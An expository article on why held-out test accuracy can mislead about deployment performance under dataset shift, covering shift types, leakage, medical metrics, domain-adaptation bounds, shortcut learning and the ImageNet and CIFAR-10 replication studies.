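# Held-out test accuracy and performance in deployment under dataset shift

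## What a held-out test measures

Held-out test accuracy is the share of correct answers a machine-learning model gives on examples its developers kept out of training. Performance in deployment is how well the same model does in actual use. Developers and buyers usually treat test accuracy as a forecast of performance in deployment. The forecast can fail when the cases in use differ from the cases in the test, a difference that statisticians call dataset shift or distribution shift.

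Most of the models discussed here learn from labelled examples, which are inputs such as photographs, scans or patient records, each paired with the correct answer. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until the outputs match most of the labels. A large model can reach that point by storing details of individual examples that do not help with other cases, so a high score on the training data is weak evidence that the model will do well on new data. Developers therefore set aside some of the data before training and score the finished model only on that part, called the held-out test set.

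### The independent-draws assumption

A test score is an estimate, and it helps to be exact about what it estimates. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, distinguish two quantities. The empirical error is the average over the n cases in the test set:

(1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's output on input xᵢ, yᵢ is the correct label, and the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected error is the average loss over the whole distribution the test set was drawn from, with each kind of case weighted by how often it occurs. Nobody can observe the expected error directly, but the empirical error is a sound estimate of it if the test data are independent of the model, the test cases are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them.

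The number of test images needed for a precise estimate of accuracy is easy to calculate. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) put the 95% confidence interval for a test of 10,000 images at no more than ±1 percentage point. The usual approximation gives a similar bound. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1−p)/n), which is largest at p = 0.5, where 1.96 standard errors equal 0.98 points for 10,000 images. Halving the interval takes four times as many images.

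That interval accounts only for chance in which test cases were sampled. It applies to deployment only if the cases there come from the same distribution as the test cases. Cases from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and cases from any other distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that developers often assume a single distribution for training, testing and use, which is usually called the closed-world assumption. Recht and colleagues, who checked this assumption by rebuilding two well-known image test sets, say that nearly all empirical evaluation in machine learning depends on it.

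Examples within a dataset may also not be independent. One public benchmark for malaria detection holds 27,558 images of single blood cells. *MalariaNet* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that these cells come from only about 200 patient slides, and that cells on one slide share a staining batch, lighting and focus. A test set of a few thousand such cells therefore carries less information than a few thousand independent draws would, and a confidence interval that ignores this is too narrow. Reusing a test set can also bias the results. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that if a team scores many models on the same test set and keeps the best, that model's test error will tend to be lower than its true error, sometimes by a lot.

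### The same model on a different mix

Suppose a model that labels images from a car's camera is right on 98% of day images and 70% of night images. Its developers test it on 10,000 images, 95% of them taken by day, and it scores 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 70 = 96.6%, give or take about 0.4 points. A delivery firm then installs it in vans that drive as much by night as by day. Its accuracy in the vans is 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 70 = 84%. Errors have risen from 34 to 160 per thousand images, though the model has not changed and the developers ran their test correctly.

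The confidence interval did not account for a drop of more than 12 points because it covers only sampling error, assuming new images come from the same distribution as the test set. Scoring the test set's night images separately would have shown the model's weakness on them, which was not visible in the average. That score would have been less precise than the overall accuracy, because with only 500 night images the interval around 70% is about ±4 points.

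Researchers describe this structure in terms of domains, which are sources of data with their own distributions, such as one hospital, one camera or one country. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of datasets for studying real shifts, treats the training data and the field data as mixtures of domains with different weights. Overall accuracy is then the weighted average of the model's accuracy in each domain. In a subpopulation shift, every domain in the field data was also present in training and only the weights change, as with the vans. The accuracy in each domain and the new weights are then enough to calculate the new overall accuracy. When the field data include a domain that was absent from training, such as a new hospital, this calculation isn't possible because the model's accuracy there hasn't been measured.

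A visible change in the inputs is not enough to predict whether performance will rise or fall. Koh and colleagues trained a model on driving images, about half of them taken in daytime, to detect which of nine kinds of object appeared in each picture. It scored 87.1% on a test set with a similar mix and 89.7% on one with no daytime images. Earlier studies had found the reverse for harder tasks, such as drawing a box around each object. Koh and colleagues suggest that tail lights make a car easy to detect at night, even though its outline is hard to trace.

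### Covariate, label and concept shift

A second way to sort shifts is by which part of the distribution has changed. Each case has an input x and a correct label y. The distribution of cases splits into how often each input occurs, P(x), and how the label depends on the input, P(y|x). It also splits into how often each label occurs, P(y), and what inputs go with that label, P(x|y). The examples below follow the chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*.

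In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a model trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs might be used on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the model was trained only on photographs. The vans are another example, since a pedestrian at night is still a pedestrian. Accuracy changes even though the correct answers stay the same, because the model is more accurate on some inputs than on others.

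In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, flu produces similar symptoms in January and July, but far more patients have it in January. Assuming that P(x|y) stays the same is natural when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x). Americans in different regions use different words for a soft drink, so the right output for a translation system depends on where the reader lives. Diagnostic criteria and job titles also change over time. Concept shift can be impossible to detect from the inputs alone. Dive into Deep Learning describes an extreme case in which the correct label for every cat becomes "dog" and the correct label for every dog becomes "cat", while the pictures do not change. Any guarantee about performance after a shift therefore needs some assumption about what has stayed fixed.

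Real dataset shifts are seldom of just one type. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) describes covariate shift and label shift as the most popular assumptions, partly because they are easy to compute with, and cites criticism that neither alone is sufficient for common tasks.

Sometimes the data don't match the setting of use even before anyone trains a model. Dive into Deep Learning gives a first-hand account of a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from sick patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it collected blood from university students instead. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or exercise, and a held-out portion of the same samples would have confirmed the result. But these features would have been little help in telling older men with the disease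 from older men without it. Features that predict the label in the training data but not in the setting of use are called shortcuts.

### Scores other than accuracy

Accuracy counts all errors equally, and medical studies in particular report other measures. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases, such as patients who have the disease, that the model flags. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are positive.

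These measures respond differently to label shift. If a screening model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 patients, half of them ill, it raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so PPV is 90%. If only ten of the 1,000 are ill, it raises nine correct alarms and 99 false ones, and PPV falls to about 8%. Accuracy is 90% in both groups, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy would see no change, even though its doctors had started dismissing most alarms.

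Many models output a probability, and users choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on that threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the model's probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it assigns a 20% risk will have the disease.

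A model can rank patients well by risk and still give them badly wrong probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a study of 894 women, its AUROC was 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, because the ranking would stay the same, but even women at extremely high risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery.

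### Leakage and wrong metrics

Two further faults can make a test score misleading even when the deployment data match the test data. The first is leakage, where information about the test cases gets into training. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found documented leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. The running list on Princeton University's website *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

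Test accuracy is often inflated because the data were split by image rather than by patient. In *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022) studied scans made up of thin slices of tissue, in which neighbouring slices look nearly identical. On one set of eye scans from 45 people, accuracy was about 90% when the images were split at random, but about 60% when each person's images were kept on the same side of the split. Across all their datasets, the inflation ranged from 5 to 30 points. It can also be slight. When Hou and colleagues kept the malaria cells from each slide together, accuracy fell from 97.1% to 95.6%. The drop was no larger than the variation between training runs, though accuracy fell for all eight network designs they tried. Splitting by image remains common. *Deep Learning for the Assessment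 of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a systematic review of models that read dental X-rays, found that only four of 16 publications confirmed that they had split by patient.

Kapoor and Narayanan also count a test set from the wrong distribution as a form of leakage. Distinguishing this problem from a bad split is useful in practice, because a team can usually repair a bad split with the data it already has, but it needs night images to measure how a model performs on them.

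The second fault is using a metric that does not measure what users need. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists unequal severity of errors among the properties developers overlook when choosing one. For ADNEX, doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated. Accuracy would weigh a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation equally. Van Calster and colleagues add that no AUROC is high enough to show by itself that a model is useful, because AUROC leaves out the consequences of errors.

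Both faults can occur in one benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains why the company dropped a widely used programming test. Models had trained on some of the solutions, which inflates scores. OpenAI also audited a set of problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of these had automatic checks that rejected correct answers, which lowers scores.

### Assurance claims and narrow systems

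An assurance claim is a stated property of a system in use, such as a maximum error rate, together with the evidence for it. In safety engineering, such claims are part of a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence linked by a structured chain of arguments. The claims hold only within a defined range of conditions, called the operational design domain.

Suppose the camera model's developers claim that it errs on at most 5% of images. The model is 98% accurate by day and 70% accurate at night, so the claim is true only if night images make up less than about 11% of the total. Checking the claim therefore requires an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input will occur, which the test score does not provide.

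These demands seem easiest to meet for a narrow system, built for one bounded task such as reading one kind of scan. Its developers can define the inputs and correct answers, and can hope to collect test cases of every kind it will meet. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite the argument that a benchmark can faithfully represent only a well-specified task, a condition that many tests of general language ability fail. Hodge and colleagues observe that as systems gain autonomy, their surroundings become less predictable, so they need stronger assurance. Even for a narrow task, though, the data may not cover every kind of input. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads, whose developers need make no claim about Chinese signs because those fall outside the design domain, but which may still fail on a rare European sign inside that domain because it appeared in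 only a handful of training images.

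## What theory guarantees when the data change

Suppose a developer knows a model's test error but has only unlabeled inputs from deployment. Theory can give an upper bound on the deployment error if the developer can quantify how far apart the test and deployment distributions are. The known bounds differ mainly in their distance measure and their assumptions about the labels.

### The total variation bound

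The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any single event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same case. One such event is "the model's answer is wrong". Its probability is the test error under the test distribution and the field error under the field distribution, so the two error rates can't differ by more than the total variation distance:

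|field error − test error| ≤ TV(test, field)

The distributions here are joint distributions of inputs and correct labels. The bound therefore covers covariate, label and concept shift in any combination.

The bound is usually too loose to be useful. For the camera model, the share of day images fell from 95% in the test set to 50% in the vans. If no day image could be mistaken for a night image, the distance between the two mixes is 0.45. Adding this to the test error of 3.4% gives an upper bound of 48.4% on the field error, which was actually 16%. If the vans also had a new camera with a slightly different resolution, no image could come from both sources. The distance would then be 1, and the bound would allow any error rate, even if the change in resolution did not affect the model's predictions.

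Without more information, no tighter bound is possible, because some models reach this one. A model that is right on every day image and wrong on every night image would go from 5% error to 50%, the full 45 points.

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) raises two objections to total variation. First, finite samples from arbitrary distributions are not enough to estimate it accurately. Second, it covers every possible set of cases, including sets on which no model of the kind in use would make errors. The paper's bound considers only the errors that a given class of models can make.

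### The domain adaptation bound

Their bound applies to tasks with two labels. Let H be the class of models that training could return, such as all linear classifiers. Then for every model h in H:

field error(h) ≤ test error(h) + D + λ

The distance D compares only the inputs. Two models in H may disagree on different shares of the test inputs and the field inputs, and D is the largest gap between those two shares over all pairs of models. The last term, λ, also depends on the labels. It is the lowest sum of test error and field error that any single model in H achieves.

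The proof compares h with that best joint model, h*. On field data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of D, their rate of disagreement on field data is at most their rate on test data plus D. On test data they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their test errors. The field error of h is therefore at most its test error plus D plus λ, where λ is the sum of the test and field errors of h*.

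A developer can estimate the first term from a held-out test set and, in principle, D from unlabelled inputs from both settings. Ben-David and colleagues show that a closely related distance can be calculated from the errors of a classifier trained to tell test inputs from field inputs. The fewer mistakes the classifier makes, the larger the distance. Estimating λ requires field labels, which the developer does not have. If λ is large, no model in the class does well in both settings, and a low test error is little reason to expect a low field error.

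The choice of H involves a tradeoff between λ and D. A richer class is more likely to contain a model that fits both settings, which lowers λ. But it also contains more pairs of models that agree on test inputs and disagree on field inputs, which raises D. If H contained every possible classifier, D would equal the total variation distance between the test and field input distributions.

Matching a few summary statistics does not make D small either. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one distribution puts its cases at −1 and +1 and the other at −2 and +2. Both have a mean of 0, but a rule that splits cases at −1.5 and one that splits them at +1.5 disagree on every case from the first distribution and on none from the second, so D is 1, its maximum.

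Estimating D from samples adds a term that depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its models can label in every possible way. For a class of VC dimension 10 and 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution, this term alone is about 20 percentage points at 95% confidence. A neural network's VC dimension can exceed its number of parameters, which is often in the millions.

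Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) reviewed 25 published bounds of this kind in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*. Even under covariate shift, and assuming that every deployment input could also occur in training, 22 of them contained a term that can't be estimated without labels from deployment. None of the original papers had computed the value of its whole bound. Breitholtz and Johansson computed four bounds for neural networks on digit images and chest X-rays, and all four upper limits on error were above 100%. Some became informative when the researchers used part of the training data to choose the reference network from which the bound measures complexity.

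Recent work has tightened the theory without removing λ. If a developer trains the most accurate model available, its error in the field is at most the lowest training error in the class, plus a distance similar to D, plus λ. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the first of these terms by changing the goal of training. The model must disagree with each candidate in the class at most about as often as that candidate disagrees with the training labels. The framework used there also allows the algorithm to return no model when the field inputs look too different from the training inputs. When it does return one, the guarantee still includes λ.

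### Why some assumption is unavoidable

No algorithm can remove the need for λ. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves this with a simple construction, given here almost in full. The inputs are closely spaced points on a line, numbered in order. Training data contain only odd-numbered points, all labelled 0. Field data contain only even-numbered points, which are all labelled 0 in one possible world and all labelled 1 in the other.

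The labelled training data and the unlabelled field inputs are the same in both worlds, so an algorithm cannot tell which world it is in, however much of this data it has. Any answer that is right in one world is wrong in the other. The model's field error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more, which is no better than tossing a coin.

For models that split the line at a cut-off, D is tiny in this example because the odd and even points interleave. Covariate shift also holds, since no point ever has two labels. So covariate shift and a small D are not enough for a guarantee. A second theorem shows that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough either. In that construction, all field inputs come from a small corner of the training range. A model could label the corner either way with almost no increase in training error, so λ is small whichever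 labelling is correct, but the algorithm can't determine which one is correct. By the bound above, a small D and a small λ together are sufficient, whether or not covariate shift holds.

The covariate shift assumption helps little because it constrains only inputs that occur in both training and deployment. When possible inputs far outnumber the samples, as with photographs, the same input hardly ever appears in both, so almost any labelling of the deployment data is consistent with the training data.

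It is reasonable to assume that real labels do not alternate from point to point and that similar inputs usually have the same label, but the guarantees this assumption gives require many training examples. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) presents one for a method that gives each field input the label of the nearest training example. The guarantee also assumes covariate shift and enough training data wherever field inputs are common. One of its error terms shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/(k+1)), where m is the number of training examples and k is the number of input features. Halving that term takes 1,024 times as many examples with nine features, and an impossible number with the thousands of pixels in an image.

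In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner also assume covariate shift. They limit how much rarer any input can be in training than in deployment, and assume that the developer knows a very simple class of models containing one that is perfect in deployment. Even then, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. For 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white images, that is about 10¹⁵ samples.

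The difficulty is clearest when deployment includes kinds of input that never occurred in training, because the training data carry no information about their labels (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). If a tenth of a hospital's scans are of such a kind, then without further assumptions those scans alone make the deployment error uncertain by ten percentage points. Statistical tests have the same problem. *Learning to Test* (2026) considers two systems that behave identically wherever baseline data exist, only one of which has the property under test in deployment. A test that falsely flags the sound system 5% of the time would then catch the faulty one at most 5% of the time.

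### Why training finds shortcuts

The impossibility theorems concern worst cases, but ordinary training doesn't always avoid them, even when the task is easy. Suppose that in a set of training photographs most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, and that the animal's shape always determines the label. A model could ignore the background and classify the animals correctly in any setting, but models trained on such data often use the background.

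Earlier explanations of why classifiers learn shortcuts relied on something that made the task hard, such as shapes that were only partly informative or backgrounds that were easier to learn. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks without these difficulties. The reliable feature (the shape) predicts the label perfectly and has the same distribution everywhere. The shortcut (the background) takes only two values in training and usually, but not always, agrees with the label. Linear classifiers still learned the shortcut, for two separate reasons.

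The first is what they call geometric skew. It concerns the classifier with the smallest weights that gets every training example right by a margin of at least 1. On real image data, fitting more examples takes larger weights. A classifier that uses shape alone has to fit every example by shape, so it needs larger weights than one that also puts some weight on the background. The background fits the majority of examples (cows on grass and camels on sand), and shape is then needed only for the few exceptions.

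Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions by shape, divided by the size needed to fit everything by shape. If the background is coded as +1 or −1, its weight in the final classifier is at least 1 − 2√r. When exceptions are rare and r is 0.01, that weight is at least 0.8. Moving a cow from grass to sand then lowers its score by at least 1.6, so any cow that was classified correctly by a margin of 1 is now misclassified. The background weight is also at most 1/r − 1, so it approaches zero as the exceptions become as hard to fit as the whole dataset and r approaches 1.

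The second reason, statistical skew, comes from how gradient descent trains the model, changing the weights in small steps that reduce the error. At the start, every example affects these steps about equally, so the common ones dominate. If the background agrees with the label in 90% of examples, its weight gets a net push of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 toward relying on the background. Later steps could undo this, but they are very small because the model already fits the data well. Even in a dataset with no geometric skew, the background's influence relative to shape fades only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, so halving the influence left after 1,000 steps would take about a million steps.

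Nagarajan and colleagues also found both effects in neural networks. To isolate statistical skew, they copied the majority images until these outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. This left the geometry unchanged, but the networks relied more on the shortcut. In another experiment, most pictures of cats and dogs were tinted blue and a few green, with no link between tint and animal. Accuracy still fell by about 20% or more when every test picture was green. The theorems cover only linear classifiers on easy tasks, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect deep networks on harder tasks to fail in many other ways.

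As with the startup's blood test, held-out data from the same source do not reveal the problem. The score also does not show how much a particular copy of the model depends on the shortcut, and this dependence can vary between training runs.

### When more training data makes field error worse

In *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (2025), Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn worked out exactly how concept shift affects ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. They assume that the correct output is a weighted sum of the input features plus noise, and that the true weights differ between training and use.

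Let κ be the length of the field weights divided by that of the training weights, and θ the angle between them. Errors here are squared, exclude noise, and are in units of the squared length of the training weights. A model with no training data outputs zero and has a field error of κ². With unlimited data, the model learns the training weights exactly and has a field error of 1 − 2κ cos θ + κ². More data therefore helps only if κ cos θ is above ½. If every weight shrinks to 40% of its training value, the untrained model has an error of 0.16 and the fully trained one 0.36.

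The threshold is sharp when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and when the developer has tuned the penalty on in-distribution data. If each feature either keeps its effect or loses it entirely, more training data increases deployment error when fewer than half keep theirs. When the features have different variances, deployment error can fall at first and then rise as the training set grows. Error on a held-out test set falls throughout, so it doesn't show this rise.

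Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, which they trained to solve regression problems from examples in the input. Under strong concept shift, adding more examples made the predictions worse, in close agreement with the theory. Experiments on two datasets of small images showed the same qualitative pattern.

### What further assumptions provide

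Developers can use theory to identify which assumptions a claim about field error needs, and stronger assumptions give lower ceilings on that error. Ben-David's overview shows that, under covariate shift, the field error is at most c times the test error if no input is more than c times as common in the field as in the test distribution. In the vans, night images are ten times as common as in the test set, so if night images otherwise look the same, the ceiling is 34% instead of 48.4%. Developers can also use these ratios to reweight test cases, a method called importance weighting. The ceiling on field error is of little use when some error is unavoidable, because that error is multiplied too, and there is no ceiling when the field contains a kind of input absent from the test distribution.

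A developer with data from several hospitals might instead assume that both these and future hospitals are drawn at random from one population of hospitals. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, derive a bound on the average error at new hospitals under this assumption. One term in the bound depends only on the number of hospitals, so adding patients at each hospital does not reduce it. At 90% confidence, this term exceeds 1 for ten hospitals, which makes the bound uninformative, and reducing it to 0.05 takes more than 6,000 hospitals.

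Other guarantees depend on knowledge of causes. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) explains that if a developer knows how the features and the label influence one another, and which of these links differ between settings, an algorithm can limit itself to associations that provably stay stable. *Moment Alignment* (2025) notes that causal assumptions and assumptions about the type of shift are sufficient for a guarantee but not necessary, so a model may do well in deployment even when these assumptions fail.

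Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, bound a deployed model's error in the field using an assumption chosen for practical use. They train a simple second model, the critic, to agree with the deployed model on test inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on field inputs. They then assume that the deployed model's error rises from test to field by no more than its disagreement with the critic does. Adding this rise in disagreement to the test error, with a small allowance for sampling, gives an upper bound on the field error. The bound held in nearly every case across a wide range of image datasets, and the few violations all involved one type of learned representation. This is good evidence for the assumption on shifts like those, but a developer facing a new shift still has to assume that it holds there.

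None of these results can show that its own assumptions hold in a particular deployment. Breitholtz and Johansson point out that no statistical test can verify covariate shift in their setting, where field labels are missing, and that bounding λ from above is as hard as the original problem. Labelled field cases would help with both, but they would also make the bounds largely unnecessary. By labelling 500 randomly chosen images from the vans, the firm could measure the 16% error directly, to within about three percentage points.

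## Rebuilding the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets

Researchers can collect and label new cases to measure a drop in accuracy that theory cannot predict. In the mildest version of this experiment, they repeat the procedure that produced a well-known test set as closely as possible, then score existing models on the new cases. If all the cases are independent draws from one distribution, the old and new scores should agree to within sampling error.

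Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost ten years. The classifiers scored differently on the new test sets than on the originals.

### Following the original recipe

CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, including 10,000 test images, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Its creators picked the images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 keywords. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword so that their new test set could have the same mix of keywords. The most common keyword in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", for example, so a new sample of ordinary airliners would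 have tested classifiers on different kinds of aircraft.

One author then took the role of the students who had chosen the original images, and selected about 9,000 candidates from the unused pictures. A second author took the role of the original researchers and removed unclear images. They sampled about 2,000 of the remaining images, now known as CIFAR-10.1, and removed near-duplicates of images in the original dataset. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete.

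ImageNet is larger and harder to copy. Its standard version has 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images. Most papers report accuracy on its 50,000 validation images, so the team rebuilt the validation set. Like the original researchers, they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for the names of each class. They took photographs uploaded just after the original collection ended and sorted them by upload date, because Flickr's relevance ranking might depend on models trained on ImageNet. The search returned 208,145 candidate images, many of them useless.

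To clean the pool, the team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and ticked those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained some original validation images, so the team could measure selection frequencies for those with the same workers. For each class, the team sorted the originals into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. The resulting set of 10,000 images, ImageNetV2, had an average selection frequency of 0.73, against 0.71 for the originals. The team also checked every picture by hand and replaced bad ones over 33 rounds, which made the set easier and raised one network's accuracy by about 4 points.

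### Three possible sources of the drop

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model went from 98.4% to 95.5%, which nearly tripled its error rate. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. The best top-five accuracy on ImageNet, which counts a model as right if any of its top five guesses is correct, fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field.

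Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two error rates into three parts. Let S be the old test set and D the distribution behind it, and let S′ and D′ be the new set and its distribution. With L for a model's error rate,

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the bias from reusing a test set, since researchers had spent years choosing designs and settings by their scores on S. The second is the distribution gap, the effect of systematic differences between the old and new images. The third is sampling error in the new set. With 10,000 images, that error is at most about 2 points even at 99.99% confidence, far too small to explain the ImageNet drop.

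That leaves adaptivity and distribution. A single model's scores can't separate them, but scores from a long series of models can help. Later models followed more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so if tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy on the new images. Scores on the new images would then level off from one model to the next while scores on the old images kept rising.

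Instead, the ranking of the models hardly changed. The ImageNet results lie close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The model that scored 82.9% on the old images scored 72.2% on the new ones, where the line predicts 71.8%. A slope above 1 means each point gained on the old set came with more than a point on the new one. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, so the gap between the worst and best models widened from 15 points on the old set to almost 28 on the new one. Years of tuning had improved accuracy on the new images too, and the newest models lost the fewest points.

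Cross-validation supports this reading. The team retrained one ImageNet network five times, each time holding out a different batch of the original training images and testing on those. Its top-five accuracy was about 92.6% every time, compared with 92.5% on the old validation images and 84.7% on the new ones. If tuning to the validation images had caused the drop, accuracy on the held-out training images should have been lower than on the old validation images. This evidence is limited, though, because researchers may also have tuned their models to the training images.

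### How much the slopes prove

Some of the steepness comes from measuring in percentage points. A model at 98% accuracy makes so few errors that even a large proportional increase in them lowers its accuracy by only a few points. The stronger CIFAR-10 models often had larger proportional increases in error than the weaker ones. In the 2018 report, errors tripled for some of the stronger models but grew by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3 for simpler networks.

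Recht and colleagues give a simple model that shows how a straight line could arise. Each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy on the whole set is

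Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

If a new test set is harder on average but equally varied, the quantity inside Φ falls by the same amount for every classifier. The published ImageNet scores fit this well, with a drop of about a third of a unit for each of three models. For the best model, the quantity fell from 0.95 to 0.59. For AlexNet, a much older network, it fell from 0.16 to −0.15 as accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. For a method that predates such networks, it fell from −0.38 to −0.70 as accuracy fell from 35.1% to 24.1%. On CIFAR-10, the drop was 0.45 for the best model and 0.50 for the worst.

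Slopes above 1 don't show that newer models are more robust to new images, because a uniformly harder test set would also produce them. The evidence against overfitting still holds, since a growing adaptivity gap would have appeared as larger drops for newer models on this scale. Recht and colleagues offer their model only as an illustration, and they acknowledge that their data can't exclude one form of overfitting. Tuning could have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would leave the ranking and the slope unchanged.

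### What made the new images harder

On CIFAR-10, the obvious explanations accounted for very little of the drop in accuracy on the new test set. About 8% of the original test images were near-duplicates of training images, but this could explain at most 1 point of the drop. Retuning one network's settings raised its accuracy on the new images from 85.3% to 85.8%. Adding half of the new images to the same network's training data raised its accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to at most 85.4%. Nine graduate students labelled the images in each set that were hardest for the models, and on average they were slightly more accurate on the new ones.

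The team also trained networks to tell old CIFAR-10 images from new ones, a method Ben-David and colleagues use to estimate the distance between two sets of inputs. The best network was right 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. It was trained on only 3,200 images, so it may have missed a real difference. Still, a developer who relied on such a check would have had no warning of the drop in accuracy, which exceeded 8 points for common networks.

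Selection frequency gave clearer results on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures, using different rules for choosing images. They checked the labels in all three sets by hand.

| Rule for choosing the ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images' selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
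| Sample from images that at least 70% of workers ticked | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the images that most workers ticked | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of selection rule changed average accuracy by 14 points, about as much as the whole spread among the networks developed after AlexNet. Images that nearly every worker selected tend to show the object clearly, and they are also easier for models to classify. Selection frequency doesn't explain the lower accuracy in the first row, because those images were chosen to match the originals on that measure.

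### A bias in the replication

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found that the original and rebuilt ImageNet test sets were less closely matched in selection frequency than they appeared, because the workers' votes were noisy. A picture's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would tick it. With only about ten votes per picture, the observed frequency can differ a good deal from the true one.

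They compare the problem to flipping every coin ten times in two piles, one of trick coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. A few of the fair coins will land heads all ten times, matching the trick coins, but they will average five heads on the next ten flips. Similarly, the raw Flickr pool contained many mediocre pictures, and some of them got high scores by chance. The original ImageNet pictures had already passed a quality filter, so their high scores were more likely to be accurate. Matching pictures by observed score therefore paired good originals with somewhat worse replacements, even though the noise in each vote count was unbiased.

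In a simplified version with made-up distributions and n votes per picture, a share n/(n + 4) of the matched set has the intended quality and the rest looks like the unfiltered pool. That share is 71% with ten votes and 91% with forty, and no finite number of votes gives a perfect match.

Engstrom and colleagues then collected 40 new votes per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the replacements, so the replacements, which had appeared to lead by 2 points, trailed by 4.5. Both frequencies were higher than in the first study, probably because the new study admitted only workers with good track records. But the bias also appears in the first study's votes. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of those votes per picture instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14, as their account predicts.

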